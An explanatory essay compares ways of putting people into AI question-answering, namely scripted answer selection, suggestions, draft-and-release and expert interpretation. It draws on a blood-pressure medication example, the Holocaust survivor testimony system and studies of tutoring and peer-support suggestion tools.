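# Human-Written, Human-Vetted and Expert-Interpreted AI Output as an Alternative to Full Automation

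## Four ways of involving people in an AI system's answers

Hospitals, companies, schools and public offices can use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer the people who write to them. In the simplest arrangement, the system replies by itself. It then produces *fully automated output*, which is text or a decision that reaches its audience without any person having written, read or approved it.

There are four main ways to build an AI system so that a person does part of the work. In *answer selection*, people write all the answers in advance and the system only chooses which one to show. In *suggestion*, a staff member writes each reply and can use or ignore the text or advice the system offers. In *draft and release*, the system writes the whole reply and a person approves, edits or replaces it before it goes out. In *expert interpretation*, the system collects and orders the relevant material,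 and a qualified person makes the judgement.

The choice of design matters a good deal when a patient asks, "Can I stop my blood-pressure tablets now that my readings are normal?" and hardly at all when someone asks about opening hours.

### What a good answer depends on

The readings may well be normal because of the tablets. Sica (2008), a hypertension specialist, answered almost exactly this question for ABC News in *Can I Stop Taking Blood Pressure-Lowering Medications*. He explained that the drug lowers blood pressure but does not permanently correct it, so the patient has to continue. The American Heart Association's patient page, *Managing High Blood Pressure Medications*, more sternly warns that even people who feel fine should never cut back or quit without consulting a health professional. NHS 111 Wales' *Medicines for high blood pressure* also says that treatment may be lifelong,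 but adds that a doctor might be able to reduce or stop it if the pressure stays under control for several years.

Research supports that last addition for a minority of patients. *Withdrawal of antihypertensive medication*, a systematic review by van der Wardt, Harrison and colleagues (2017), pooled studies of people who had stopped their tablets. About 38% were still below the threshold for treatment after six months, 40% after one year and 26% after two years or longer. The figure can rise because different studies supplied the data for each period. These numbers are rough because many of the studies were small, their thresholds for systolic pressure ranged from 135 to 200 mmHg, and the more recent studies found less success at one year. Patients who took a single drug and had lower pressure before stopping tended to do better. Most studies excluded people who had already had a stroke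 or heart trouble, so the safety of stopping remains unknown for patients at high cardiovascular risk. Lee and Lee (2023) point out in *Withdrawal of antihypertensive medication in young to middle-aged adults* that several recent guidelines nonetheless allow doctors to reduce or stop the drugs gradually in some patients with long-controlled pressure.

A good answer therefore depends on how many drugs the patient takes, how low his blood pressure has been and for how long, and whether he has ever had a stroke, none of which his question mentions. It also depends on how much he minds taking the tablets.

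### How a language model produces an answer

Most current systems of this kind use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate how a given text will continue. The model takes the question and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then draws one token, adds it to the answer and repeats this until the answer is complete.

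The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the words "If your readings are normal, you" the model assigns "should" a probability of 60% and "may" a probability of 25%. Most patients will read that they should keep taking the tablets. One in four will get "may" instead, and since each token depends on all the earlier ones, the rest of that reply can give quite different advice. An operator can remove most of this variation by setting the software to take the most likely token every time. Rephrasing the question, an earlier message in the conversation or a new version of the model can still change the answer.

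Many systems add *retrieval*. Before the model writes, a program searches a chosen collection, such as a hospital's own leaflets, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input alongside the question. In *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) skipped the search and gave the model each question with a document that contained the information needed to answer it. In both arrangements the model can draw on a known source, but it still generates its own wording. It might turn the Welsh passage into "your doctor may stop your treatment" and omit the condition about several years of control.

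Retrieval therefore does not remove the difference between live and scripted output. *Live output* is text that a model generates at the moment of use, whether or not a person then checks it. *Scripted output* is text or recordings that people finalized before use, which the system can select but not alter.

### The patient's question under each design

Suppose first that the hospital automates the whole exchange. The patient types his question into an app and reads a reply a few seconds later. The reply may be very good, and the model may ask how many drugs he takes before answering. But if the reply leaves out the advice to see a doctor, nobody at the hospital will know, because nobody there has read it. The hospital can add *guardrails*, which are automatic checks or rules that block or change certain inputs or outputs. It can also use *deferral*, where the system passes a case to a person,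 usually when the estimated risk is above a threshold. Some automation already goes beyond advice. In a Utah pilot, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, an AI system is to renew prescriptions by itself once doctors have reviewed the first 250 in each class of drug.

With answer selection, the hospital loads finished texts into the system, perhaps including Sica's column and the Welsh page. The model compares the patient's question with these texts and shows the closest match. Doctors can check every text before any patient sees it, but they cannot check in advance whether the model will choose the right one for a given question. Mayo Clinic's *Blood pressure medication*, for example, answers a related question, whether the tablets are still necessary after weight loss. A patient who has lost weight learns from it that he might be able to stop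 completely, though never on his own. The text is sound, but it would mislead someone whose weight has not changed. The system may also contain no suitable text for a patient who takes three drugs and has had a stroke.

In a suggestion system, the model helps a nurse, who writes the reply to the patient herself. The patient's question appears in her inbox beside a passage from the Welsh page and a prompt to check the record for a past stroke. This help may or may not improve her reply. Song and colleagues found that merely combining people with AI did not guarantee better answers.

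In draft and release, the nurse opens the same message and finds a complete reply, addressed to the patient by name. She can send it, change it or throw it away. On a busy day she can send a page of text that she has barely skimmed, whereas with only a suggestion she would still have to write something. Researchers use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, and a finished draft makes that easy to do.

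Under expert interpretation, the model prepares information for the patient's doctor and does not advise the patient. It collects his answers to questions about dizziness, other illnesses and his readings at home, adds the drug list and a year of measurements from his record, and presents all this to the doctor with the relevant passages of the guidelines. The doctor decides whether to try withdrawing medication and tells the patient. The model's summary still influences that decision. If it omits a minor stroke from some years ago, the doctor will assess the patient as healthier than he is.

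| Design | Who chooses the words | Who makes the judgement | When the person acts | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | The model | No person | Not at all in this exchange | A reply that the model has just written |
| Answer selection | The people who wrote the stock of answers | The writers settle the general advice; the model settles which advice fits this question | Before the exchange | A fixed text, which can carry its writer's name and date |
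| Suggestion | The nurse, who may borrow phrases | The nurse | During the exchange, while writing | The nurse's own message, usually without the suggestion |
| Draft and release | The model, except where the nurse edits | The nurse, if she weighs the case before release; otherwise no person | During the exchange, between draft and dispatch | A message in the nurse's name, mostly or wholly in the model's words |
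| Expert interpretation | The doctor, for the decision; the model, for the summary behind it | The doctor | After the model has questioned the patient and gathered the record | The doctor's decision, with or without the summary |

Real services combine these designs. A hospital might use scripted answers for its fifty most common questions, drafts for routine messages, and a doctor for anything that involves stopping a drug.

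### Why "human in the loop" says little

All such arrangements are commonly called "human in the loop". Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019) gives the appealing version, which treats automation as "the selective inclusion of human participation" rather than the removal of people. The label has several origins, and the person's job differs in each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model.

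In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. This is close to how most regulators think, but they add that it is misleading, and the blood-pressure case shows how. The nurse who writes every word of her reply and the nurse who clicks "approve" on forty drafts in ten minutes are both in the loop. The specialist who wrote a scripted answer is outside it because he had no part in this patient's case, even though the patient reads only his words.

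*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead proposes classifying the person's role by what would happen if they did nothing. If no output can then take effect, the person is a "gate", and Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for this role. If the output goes ahead by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a "switch", or "on the loop". Changing one setting can turn a gate into a switch, for example if the hospital decides to send drafts after ten minutes unless the nurse objects. An established ten-level scale of automation puts approval at level five and a timed veto at level six, which suggests a small difference in degree. Baum and Laux regard it as a difference in kind. The example supports them, because any draft the nurse does not get to within ten minutes reaches the patient as fully automated output.

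An approval gate does not guarantee scrutiny either. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" each time but exercises no judgement does not oversee anything, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect the patient better. They also distinguish judgements a person forms independently from those formed through the system, by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A doctor who could have worked through the record herself passes this test, but one who learned which patients are at risk entirely from years of the system's own risk scores may not, and if she fails, she is a weak check on those scores.

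Organisations can also benefit from the vagueness. European data-protection rules did not cover systems in which a human played a role, and *Humanwashing* (2026) describes this as an incentive to claim a human in the loop without saying more about what that human does.

### Three reasons for involving a person

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of role that a person might fill, including corrective, accountability, dignitary and "warm body" roles. For systems that answer questions, the case for involving a person rests mainly on the possible benefits of the first three: fewer errors, someone accountable for the result, and a judgement made by a person. A design can provide one of these benefits without the others.

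Whether a person reduces errors can be measured, usually by the *catch rate*, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects. If five drafts in a hundred contain dangerous advice and the nurse catches three, her catch rate is 60% and two patients still receive the advice. Any mistakes she adds while editing reduce the benefit of her review. If the model improves until her changes do more harm than good, reducing errors is no longer a reason to employ her.

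Even after such an improvement, someone would still need to answer for the result. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, and *liability* is its legal form, the duty to pay or be sanctioned. If the patient stops his tablets and has a stroke, his family will want to know why the hospital gave that advice, and they may also want compensation. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company behind the Utah pilot has malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard. Such insurance could compensate the family, but it would not provide a person who weighed the case and can explain the decision.

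Some people want a doctor to have thought about them, as well as a correct answer that someone is responsible for, much as a litigant may want a judge to have decided the case. Here it helps to separate two senses of authorship. As Gill (2023) explains in *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the ordinary notion of a speaker into three roles: the animator, who utters the words; the author, who selected them; and the principal, whose ideas or beliefs they express. For AI-assisted answers, the useful distinction is between the *author of the text*, who chose the words, and the *author of the judgement*, who weighed the matter and settled it.

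When a nurse thinks through a model's draft and sends it unchanged, the judgement is hers even though the model wrote the text. If she sends it unread, it goes out under her name without anyone having made the judgement. The writer of a scripted answer has not judged the individual case. Sica chose every word of his column and holds the general view in it, but he has never considered whether this particular patient can stop.

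## Choosing among answers that people wrote in advance

Dimensions in Testimony is a collection of filmed interviews with Holocaust survivors and other witnesses to history. Visitors ask the person on screen questions aloud, and software plays the recorded reply that fits best. The USC Shoah Foundation, which developed the collection, asks each person about 1,000 questions and stores every answer as a separate clip. Gamber (2025) reports in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* that over a dozen museums use the recordings. Developers have also used answer selection in systems such as the mental-health app Woebot and Dubai's Virtual Ifta, which handles religious questions.

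The museum system is useful for studying the design because its engineers published how it works and how often it fails. It is also a strict case because some of the speakers have died and can't add to or correct their answers. The Illinois Holocaust Museum still shows Aaron Elster's replies eight years after his death, according to CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026).

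### Collecting the questions and filming the answers

The first full system features Pinchas Gutter, a survivor from Łódź, Poland, who had already been telling his story to audiences for well over a decade. Before filming him, the team had to guess what people would ask. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes how they did it. One team member with twenty years of experience in the field listed questions that museum visitors commonly ask survivors, and outside experts added to the list until it held 99. At a commemoration event in New Jersey, an audience of mostly students wrote down another 746.

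In March 2014 Gutter answered questions for five days. The team cut the film into 1,420 clips, ranging from a bare "yes" to stories several minutes long. He also recorded replies, such as a request to repeat the question, for when the system had no suitable answer to play. To get enough of these replies, the interviewers asked him to repeat himself, or asked him questions after telling him not to answer them directly.

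The team then tested the clips before building the software that would choose among them. About 120 people talked to the recordings while trained operators picked each reply by hand. At least 58% of what the participants said had a suitable reply, though only about 29% of it matched the experts' 99 questions. Four people used exactly the same words to ask where Gutter lives now, and no clip answered that directly. Several assumed that he had emigrated to the United States, and many wanted to know about his profession and his children. Gutter recorded 597 more clips in August to fill the gaps. On three days of testing the following winter, between 95% and 98% of visitors' remarks had a suitable reply in the two sets of clips.

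A hospital that writes its stock of answers from the staff's experience should expect the same kind of gap. Experts know many of the common questions, but they cannot list everything patients will ask, so the hospital needs to collect real messages and write a second batch of answers.

In answer selection, people do most of the work before the first visitor arrives, and this project took a lot of work. Gamber reports that the original studio used over 100 cameras and cost $2.5 million. Elster remembered a gruelling week of sitting still under bright lights, wearing the same clothes every day and answering difficult questions.

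### Matching a question to a clip

The visitor presses a button and speaks, and speech-recognition software turns the words into text. A program called NPCEditor then has to find the right clip. An ordinary word search would often fail because a question and its answer may have no words in common. For example, the right clip for "What was your profession?" is one in which Gutter says he became a credit manager in a finance company.

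NPCEditor therefore predicts which words a good answer would contain and looks for a clip that contains them. It learns from pairs in which people have linked a question to a suitable clip. Alavi, Leuski and Traum (2020), in *Which Model Should We Use for a Real-World Conversational Dialogue System?*, give the calculation. The program compares the visitor's question with every stored question and gives each pair a weight, which is higher the better the words of the stored question match the visitor's. It then averages over the stored answers:

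predicted share of a word = sum over all pairs of (weight of the pair × share of the word in that pair's answer)

Suppose a visitor asks, "What did you do for a living?" and only two stored questions resemble this one (the numbers are invented). "What was your job?" gets a weight of 90% and "Where do you live?" gets 10%. If "company" makes up 5% of the words in the answer to the first and never occurs in the answer to the second, its predicted share is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0% = 4.5%. The program repeats this for every word in the collection of answers, which gives it a profile of the ideal reply. It then measures how far each clip departs from that profile, with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

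distance = sum over all words of (predicted share × log(predicted share ÷ share in the clip))

The clip with the smallest distance ranks first. The program mixes each clip's word frequencies with those of the whole collection so that a single missing word doesn't rule out a clip.

This method handles unusual phrasing and misheard words fairly well, because the other words in the question still count. But as Pal, Leuski and Traum (2022) point out in *Comparing Statistical Models for Retrieval based Question-answering Dialogue*, it largely ignores word order and treats synonyms as separate words, so it can fail on a rare word even when the training questions contain a common equivalent.

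### The answer threshold

Some clip always ranks first, even if none fits, so NPCEditor plays the top clip only if its confidence in that clip reaches a threshold. Otherwise it plays an "off-topic" clip, in which Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question or changes the subject. NPCEditor sets the threshold during training to best balance playing unsuitable clips against rejecting suitable ones.

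The system also avoids repeating clips. If it has played the top clip within the last four turns and another clip passes the threshold, it plays the other one. If only recently used clips pass, it repeats one of them, because the designers consider a repeated answer better than an off-topic or inappropriate one.

The table shows three questions in a row, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.50. Higher scores mean greater confidence.

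| Clip | "What did you eat in the camps?" | "Were you always hungry?" | "What did the guards eat?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rations in the camps | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Life in the ghetto | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| His favourite food | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| The system plays | Rations in the camps | Life in the ghetto | An off-topic clip |

The second visitor hears the ghetto clip because the system has just played the rations clip. If the ghetto clip had scored 0.48, the second visitor would have heard the rations clip again. No clip reaches 0.50 for the third question, so Gutter asks the visitor to repeat it.

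If the system repeatedly fails to find a match, it plays the off-topic clips in a fixed order. Gutter first asks for a repetition, then says that he doesn't know, then that he can't answer. On the fourth failure he suggests another topic, and on the fifth he tells a story of his own. One successful match resets the sequence.

Traum, Jones and colleagues write in *New Dimensions in Testimony* that giving no answer is usually better than giving an inappropriate one. For example, a visitor to the Illinois museum asked, "Have you ever met Hitler?" and the speech recogniser produced "mermaid Hitler". The system played a request to repeat the question, the visitor rephrased it, and the system played Gutter's real answer. The request took a few seconds and made it obvious that something had gone wrong. A visitor who hears the wrong clip may think the survivor has dodged the question, or may mistake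 the clip for his answer.

Refusals can still withhold good answers. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of 400 questions, all of which had a suitable clip, so every refusal was needless. When the threshold was set so that the system refused 20% of the questions, about 16% got a wrong answer and 64% a good one. At 30% refusals, wrong answers fell to about 11% and good ones to just under 60%. The stricter threshold added about 40 refusals, which replaced about 20 wrong answers and 20 good ones.

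Whether the stricter setting is worth using depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer does *w*. Turning 20 wrong answers into refusals prevents 20 × (*w* − 1) units of harm, and turning 20 good answers into refusals adds 20. The stricter setting is therefore better only if *w* is greater than 2, meaning a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as a refusal. In a museum, either setting could be better. For a patient who wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, a wrong answer is surely far more than twice as bad as "please ask your doctor", so the hospital should set its threshold much higher.

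### Missing answers and missed answers

Traum, Jones and colleagues report that the collection of over 1,700 recorded utterances could address 95% of visitors' questions, but the system returned an appropriate answer only somewhat more than two thirds of the time. In the more detailed test, Traum, Georgila and colleagues found a slightly lower share, 60% to 66%, even though they left out questions with no suitable clip.

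The two figures measure different failures. The first is that nobody recorded an answer to the question. At a large demonstration about two weeks after the trial conversations, for example, two people independently asked where in Poland Łódź is, a question that had never come up in the team's formal testing. The second is that the system fails to find an answer that exists. One speech recogniser transcribed "Where is Łódź?" as "where is lunch", so even a perfect collection of answers would have been little help. By these figures, the second failure was several times as common as the first.

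The distinction matters to the operator because the repairs are different. If the collection has no answer, someone has to write or film one, but if the system failed to find an existing answer, it may be enough to link the question to the right clip. Trained staff at the USC Shoah Foundation review the logs and add such links. In the 2015 test, adding linked questions from trial conversations to those from the interviews cut errors by about a third. Someone who knows the collection has to read the questions to tell which repair is needed, because visitors hear the same "I can't answer that" in both cases and a count of refusals doesn't separate them.

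Museum visitors seem to tolerate wrong clips fairly well. Most of these clips were at least on a related topic, and many told an interesting story. In a small survey, 72% of 25 students who had talked to the recordings felt that they could connect with the survivor's story, compared with 57% of 28 students who had met a living survivor. The activity kept the attention of 80% of the first group and 100% of the second. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the students met different survivors and the researchers did not show that the differences were meaningful. One student said that the errors had led him and others to ask less specific questions, which would make the system look better than it is.

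A hospital could not count on the same tolerance. There, a wrong answer that is related to the question, such as the weight-loss advice in the earlier example, is more dangerous than an absurd one because the patient is less likely to notice the error.

### What newer models change

Later work on Gutter's recordings shows that a newer model can choose worse than an older one. Alavi and colleagues compared NPCEditor with an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word. Each had to choose among 1,444 replies. NPCEditor ranked a suitable reply first 76% of the time, and the LSTM did so at most 12% of the time. The LSTM had done well on a much larger collection of technical-support conversations, but tens of thousands of examples from one survivor's interviews were too few for it.

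Pal and colleagues tried embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used versions of BERT, a language model already trained to represent words such as "job" and "profession" as close in meaning. BERT still did worse than NPCEditor when it matched questions directly to answers. It did better when it compared the visitor's question with earlier questions and played the reply that people had linked to the closest one. With this method, a relevant reply ranked first for 93.57% of 995 new questions, compared with 90.75% for NPCEditor.

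The amount of data seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. On the smaller 2015 collection, the same two methods reached only 74.25% and 72.50%. The larger collection had nearly three times as many questions, mostly from real audiences. The test questions also differed, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions. Question matching always finds a nearest earlier question, however different, so it needs a threshold as much as the older method did.

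A current language model can make the final choice. The developer gives it the visitor's question, the last few exchanges and perhaps the twenty clips that an embedding search ranked highest. The software accepts only a clip number or "none" as output. Including the earlier exchanges could help with follow-up questions such as "And your sister?", which make sense only in context. Traum, Jones and colleagues list poor tracking of context among the causes of missed answers. The model can still choose badly, and the developer would have to test how often it picks a clip when it should return "none". But it cannot attribute new words to Gutter, because the software plays only his recordings.

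### The decision against generated speech

The designers joined the clips of Gutter with visible half-second dissolves, so viewers can see where each answer ends, and every frame comes from the original interview. Traum, Jones and colleagues note that 3D animation could in theory have hidden the joins by adjusting his posture, clothing and even facial expression. The designers also left in the long pauses in which he gathers his thoughts. The Foundation describes this approach as a promise to the survivors and their families.

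The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York made the same choice when it opened an installation with ten survivors in 2025. The system plays whole answers, sometimes from several survivors in turn. The museum's publicity, in Mann Publications' *Museum of Jewish Heritage Launches New AI Installation and Web Resource*, stresses that the system does not generate "new or composite responses".

By contrast, *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) describes a growing effort to build "digital duplicates", semi-autonomous recreations of living and dead people. In *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, Ginsburg (2026) attacked Germany's Social Democratic Party for using AI to bring a victim of Nazi persecution "to speech", and called such projects a sacrilege. Küchler (2026) argues more soberly in *Protecting Holocaust memory in the age of AI will be harder*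 that simulated voices create a familiarity that feels like understanding.

The case for fixed recordings is very strong for testimony, because testimony is evidence and its value depends on the witness having actually said it. A generated sentence about hunger in the camps might be accurate in every detail and would still not be Gutter's testimony. It would also give people who deny the Holocaust a real example of a fabricated witness. A generated survivor would have the advantage of being able to answer follow-ups and the few questions nobody anticipated, in any language. The case for fixed recordings is much weaker for a hospital's advice on when to take a tablet, where any correct and clear wording will do.

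### Approved replies and inserted quotations

Google's Smart Reply, which its engineers described in 2016, combined answer selection with suggestion for email. Below an incoming message, the app offered up to three short replies, and the user could tap one and edit it before sending. The neural network behind it could compose replies freely, but Google had it score entries from an approved set and grouped these by meaning so that the user did not get three versions of "yes". The approved set could keep out garbled or offensive text, but only the user knew whether a reply such as "I'll be there" was true.

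In another variant, a model writes connecting text but does not reproduce the quotations itself. The developer divides an approved source into numbered passages. The model reads them, writes a sentence or two, and puts a passage number where the quotation should go. Ordinary software then copies that passage into the reply, or blocks the reply if the number does not exist. A patient might read two sentences from the model and then the Welsh health service's advice on long-term control, word for word.

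Retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for the retrieval described earlier, differs in its last step, where a language model writes the answer. *ALIVE* (2025), a system for recorded lectures, is a typical example. When a student pauses the video to ask a question, the software finds the relevant lecture segments and passes them to a language model, with instructions to keep its explanation grounded in them. The model then writes the explanation, and an avatar can speak it. The model may still drop a condition that the lecturer included. When software inserts quotations instead, it guarantees the wording of the quoted part.

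That guarantee covers only the quotation, which is scripted output. The sentences around it are live output and can be wrong. If the model introduces the Welsh passage with "Since your readings are normal, this applies to you", the patient may stop taking his tablets even though the quotation is accurate. A developer can prevent this by replacing the model's sentences with fixed ones, such as "The following passage may be relevant", but the reply will sound stiffer.

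### What vetting cannot prevent

A system can mislead someone even when people have checked every answer in its collection, most commonly by giving a true answer to the wrong question. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, the question "When did you immigrate to the USA?" brought up Gutter's statement that he emigrated to Canada in 1985. A visitor would probably notice that mismatch, but mismatches are harder to notice when the answer is short. When asked whether Donald Trump is a good president, one of the models chose a clip in which Gutter says "Yes", although the suitable reply was that he had no answer for that. The recording is genuine, but using it there would have attributed to him a political opinion that he never expressed. The threshold for choosing a short clip should be higher than for a long one, because a long answer usually makes clear what it is about.

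An answer can also go out of date. When asked his age, Gutter says in one clip that he was born in 1932, that "we are now in two thousand and fourteen", and that the visitor can work it out. A visitor who does that sum in 2026 gets 82, about twelve years too few. Artstein and colleagues accept this because they regard the conversation as archival, and they expect future visitors to place it in its time. A museum can reasonably ask that of visitors, but a hospital cannot expect patients to know that guidelines have changed. Sica's column, for example, predates the recent guidelines that let doctors reduce treatment for some patients. Each medical text therefore needs a date and a person responsible for withdrawing it.

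Finally, a quotation can lose context that its meaning depends on. If a developer splits the Welsh page into single sentences, the system may correctly quote that a doctor might be able to stop the treatment but omit the next passage, which says this depends on several years of control. Using longer passages or playing each answer whole reduces this risk but does not remove it. Gamber had to ask the recording of Renée Firestone, a survivor of Auschwitz-Birkenau, several questions about each relative before she knew what had happened to the family, so a visitor who stops after one question learns only part of the story. The missing context can also be visual. *AI could strip context from Holocaust testimonies, Israel study warns* (Benson, 2026) describes a poem that Eva Schulzová, a girl in the Theresienstadt ghetto, wrote and illustrated shortly before her deportation to Auschwitz. Software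 recovered much of the text but weakened its connection to her drawings, which were part of her account of life there.

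## Suggestions and drafts that a person edits or approves

Fixed answers don't help when a patient asks something nobody foresaw. Both suggestion and draft-and-release can handle such a question, because the model writes new text and a nurse decides what the patient gets. The two designs can look nearly the same on the nurse's screen, with the model's text beside the patient's message.

When a nurse answers a patient's message, a suggestion goes unused by default because her reply box stays empty until she adds something. A draft already fills the box, so she can send it with one click. Under either design, the patient gets no reply if the nurse never opens the message.

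### How the default changes the reply

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the nurse needs three minutes to write a reply herself and two minutes to check a finished draft against the patient's record. The draft saves her one minute if she checks it and nearly three if she sends it unread. Most of the possible time savings therefore come from skipping the check that the hospital involved her to do.

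The first text the nurse sees also affects what she thinks about. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting point *anchoring*. If the draft discusses the patient's readings at home, she will probably check what it says about them, but she is less likely to notice that it never mentions strokes, because there is no sentence about strokes to correct. A nurse who starts from an empty box might ask about strokes first. A suggestion can also anchor her, so some designs show it only when she asks.

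The final wording differs for similar reasons. A reply she wrote with the help of a suggestion has her own structure and perhaps a phrase from the model. An edited draft usually keeps the model's structure and most of its sentences, including some she wouldn't have written but sees no reason to delete.

A full-length suggestion with an "insert" button is almost a draft. Gao and Jiang tested this borderline case in *Evaluating Human-AI Hybrid Conversational Systems with Chatbot Message Suggestions* (2021). They paid online workers to answer general-knowledge questions in a chat window. Some workers started with a blank message box and could click a suggestion to insert it. Others started with the top suggestion already in the box.

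Pre-filling the box cut the time per answer by about 16% and roughly doubled the odds that a worker sent a suggestion unchanged. For example, if half of the workers with a blank box did so, about two thirds of those with a pre-filled box would. One analysis found no overall difference in quality, and another found a very small improvement. The default changed how people worked much more than it changed their answers, probably in part because many workers with a blank box also inserted a suggestion and sent it unchanged.

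### When the suggestions are poor

The quality of the suggestions mattered far more. Gao and Jiang compared four chatbots with a group of 50 workers who had no help. Three of the chatbots retrieved existing sentences and one generated new ones. Other workers rated the 10,435 answers from 1 to 5. The researchers created a good and a bad version of the same system by letting one chatbot search a collection of chats that included the real reply to each question, then removing those replies.

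| Source of the suggestions | Rating of the chatbot's own answer | Rating of the workers' answers | Workers' answers identical to a suggestion | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.74 | – | 31.2 |
| Chats that included the real reply | 3.87 | 3.89 | 68% | 21.8 |
| Wikipedia | 3.68 | 3.77 | 56% | 24.4 |
| Generated text | 3.10 | 3.43 | 59% | 20.5 |
| Chats without the real reply | 2.84 | 3.35 | 44% | 27.6 |

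Workers improved on the two poor chatbots' answers, but closed only about half of the gap between those and the answers of people who saw no suggestions. They could always have ignored the suggestions, and would have given better answers if they had. Anchoring is one explanation. Across the three retrieval systems, when the top suggestion scored one point higher, the final answer tended to score about 0.36 points higher, other things being equal.

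The pay is another possible explanation. Workers earned 25 cents for five minutes, and the 10% who completed the most answers of acceptable quality got a bonus, so it made sense to send the first tolerable text. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what careful people can do with bad suggestions, but it is a fairly good guide to what tired people with a long queue might do.

Suggestions from the chatbots of 2021, which were much weaker than current models, made people's answers worse. A later experiment raises doubt about whether people improve a stronger model's answers. Song and colleagues gave 31 people a reference document and, in most conditions, access to GPT-4 to help them answer questions about iPhones. When 106 other people compared the results, they ranked GPT-4's unaided answers above those that people wrote with or without it, although the differences in overall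 quality were not statistically significant.

Song and colleagues also compared just the seven best answers from each condition. In that comparison, people with access to GPT-4 beat GPT-4 alone in two of the three set-ups. But picking the best answers afterwards favours the group whose answers vary most in quality, and the hospital can't send patients only its best replies.

### Suggestions for tutors and peer supporters

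Suggestions have helped most clearly when they gave inexperienced people some of an expert's skill. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with tutors who taught maths by text chat to children in a school district in the southern United States. When a tutor presses a button in the chat window, the software removes names from the last ten messages and sends the messages to GPT-4 with the lesson topic and a teaching strategy, such as giving a hint. The tutor sees three possible replies and can edit one, request a new version or choose a different strategy. The researchers based the model's instructions on how experienced teachers, thinking aloud, said they would respond to students' mistakes.

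The trial ran from late March to mid-May 2024 and covered 4,136 sessions and 1,013 students. The researchers randomly gave the button to about half of the 783 tutors. At the end of a lesson, each student takes a short test without the tutor's help and must pass it to move on. Students passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the button and in 62% when the tutor did not. The benefit was smaller for better tutors. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% among the lowest-rated tutors and from 61% to 68% among the least experienced. With the button, these tutors did about as well as the best tutors did without it.

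Tutors used the button in only about 29% of the sessions where they had it, and more than a third of them never used it. This shows how a suggestion's default works in practice: a busy tutor who does nothing simply teaches as before. It also means that the four-point gain is an average over many sessions in which the tool did nothing visible. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect in the sessions where tutors did use it at about 14 points, which is roughly the average gain divided by the share of sessions with any use:

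4 points ÷ 0.29 ≈ 14 points

The calculation assumes that having the button makes no difference in the other sessions. That may not be quite true, since tutors can remember earlier suggestions, and those with the button had received extra training. If either helped in the other sessions, the 14-point estimate would be too high.

The effect on the tutors' language was modest. In about 241,000 messages, the odds that a tutor asked a student to explain their reasoning were about 10% higher with the tool, and the odds of generic praise such as "That's a good try!" were about 9% lower. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the children and said they had to simplify them. That extra work may be one reason so many tutors didn't use the button, but it also made the tutors who simplified suggestions think about what the child would understand.

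The evidence for lasting learning is weaker. Wang and colleagues had planned to use the end-of-year maths test as their main outcome, but students kept switching between tutors with and without the button, so few had much exposure to it. They found no significant effect on test scores. One of the two lead authors also worked part-time for the tutoring company, building the tool into its platform.

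A similar pattern had appeared a year earlier in mental health. HAILEY is a tool for volunteers who answer distressed people on the online support network TalkLife. It reads a volunteer's unfinished reply and suggests sentences to add or replace. In a randomized trial with 300 volunteers, published in 2023, replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6% higher for empathy. The increase was 38.9% among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support. A computer program scored the replies, and no distressed person read them because the trial took place outside the live service. The trial therefore shows that suggestions can raise these scores, but not that the replies would have made people who needed support feel better.

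These are early results. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. They concluded that such support can improve tutoring, particularly by less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Susanna Loeb co-wrote both this review and the Tutor CoPilot study, so the conclusion isn't fully independent. An update by the AI Hub for Education later that year counted 52 such papers, with evidence growing faster on tools that students use directly than on tools for the people who teach them.

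### Drafts for maths tutors

Draft and release has spread to settings with very different stakes. Hospitals use it for replies to patients' messages, and the arbitration body AAA-ICDR uses it for awards that a human arbitrator revises and signs. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes one of the most detailed trials, which took place in British maths lessons.

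Every question on Eedi's maths platform has one right answer and three wrong ones, each linked to a known misconception. When a student gets the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offers help. Between 13 May and 30 June 2025, the team compared three kinds of help for 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

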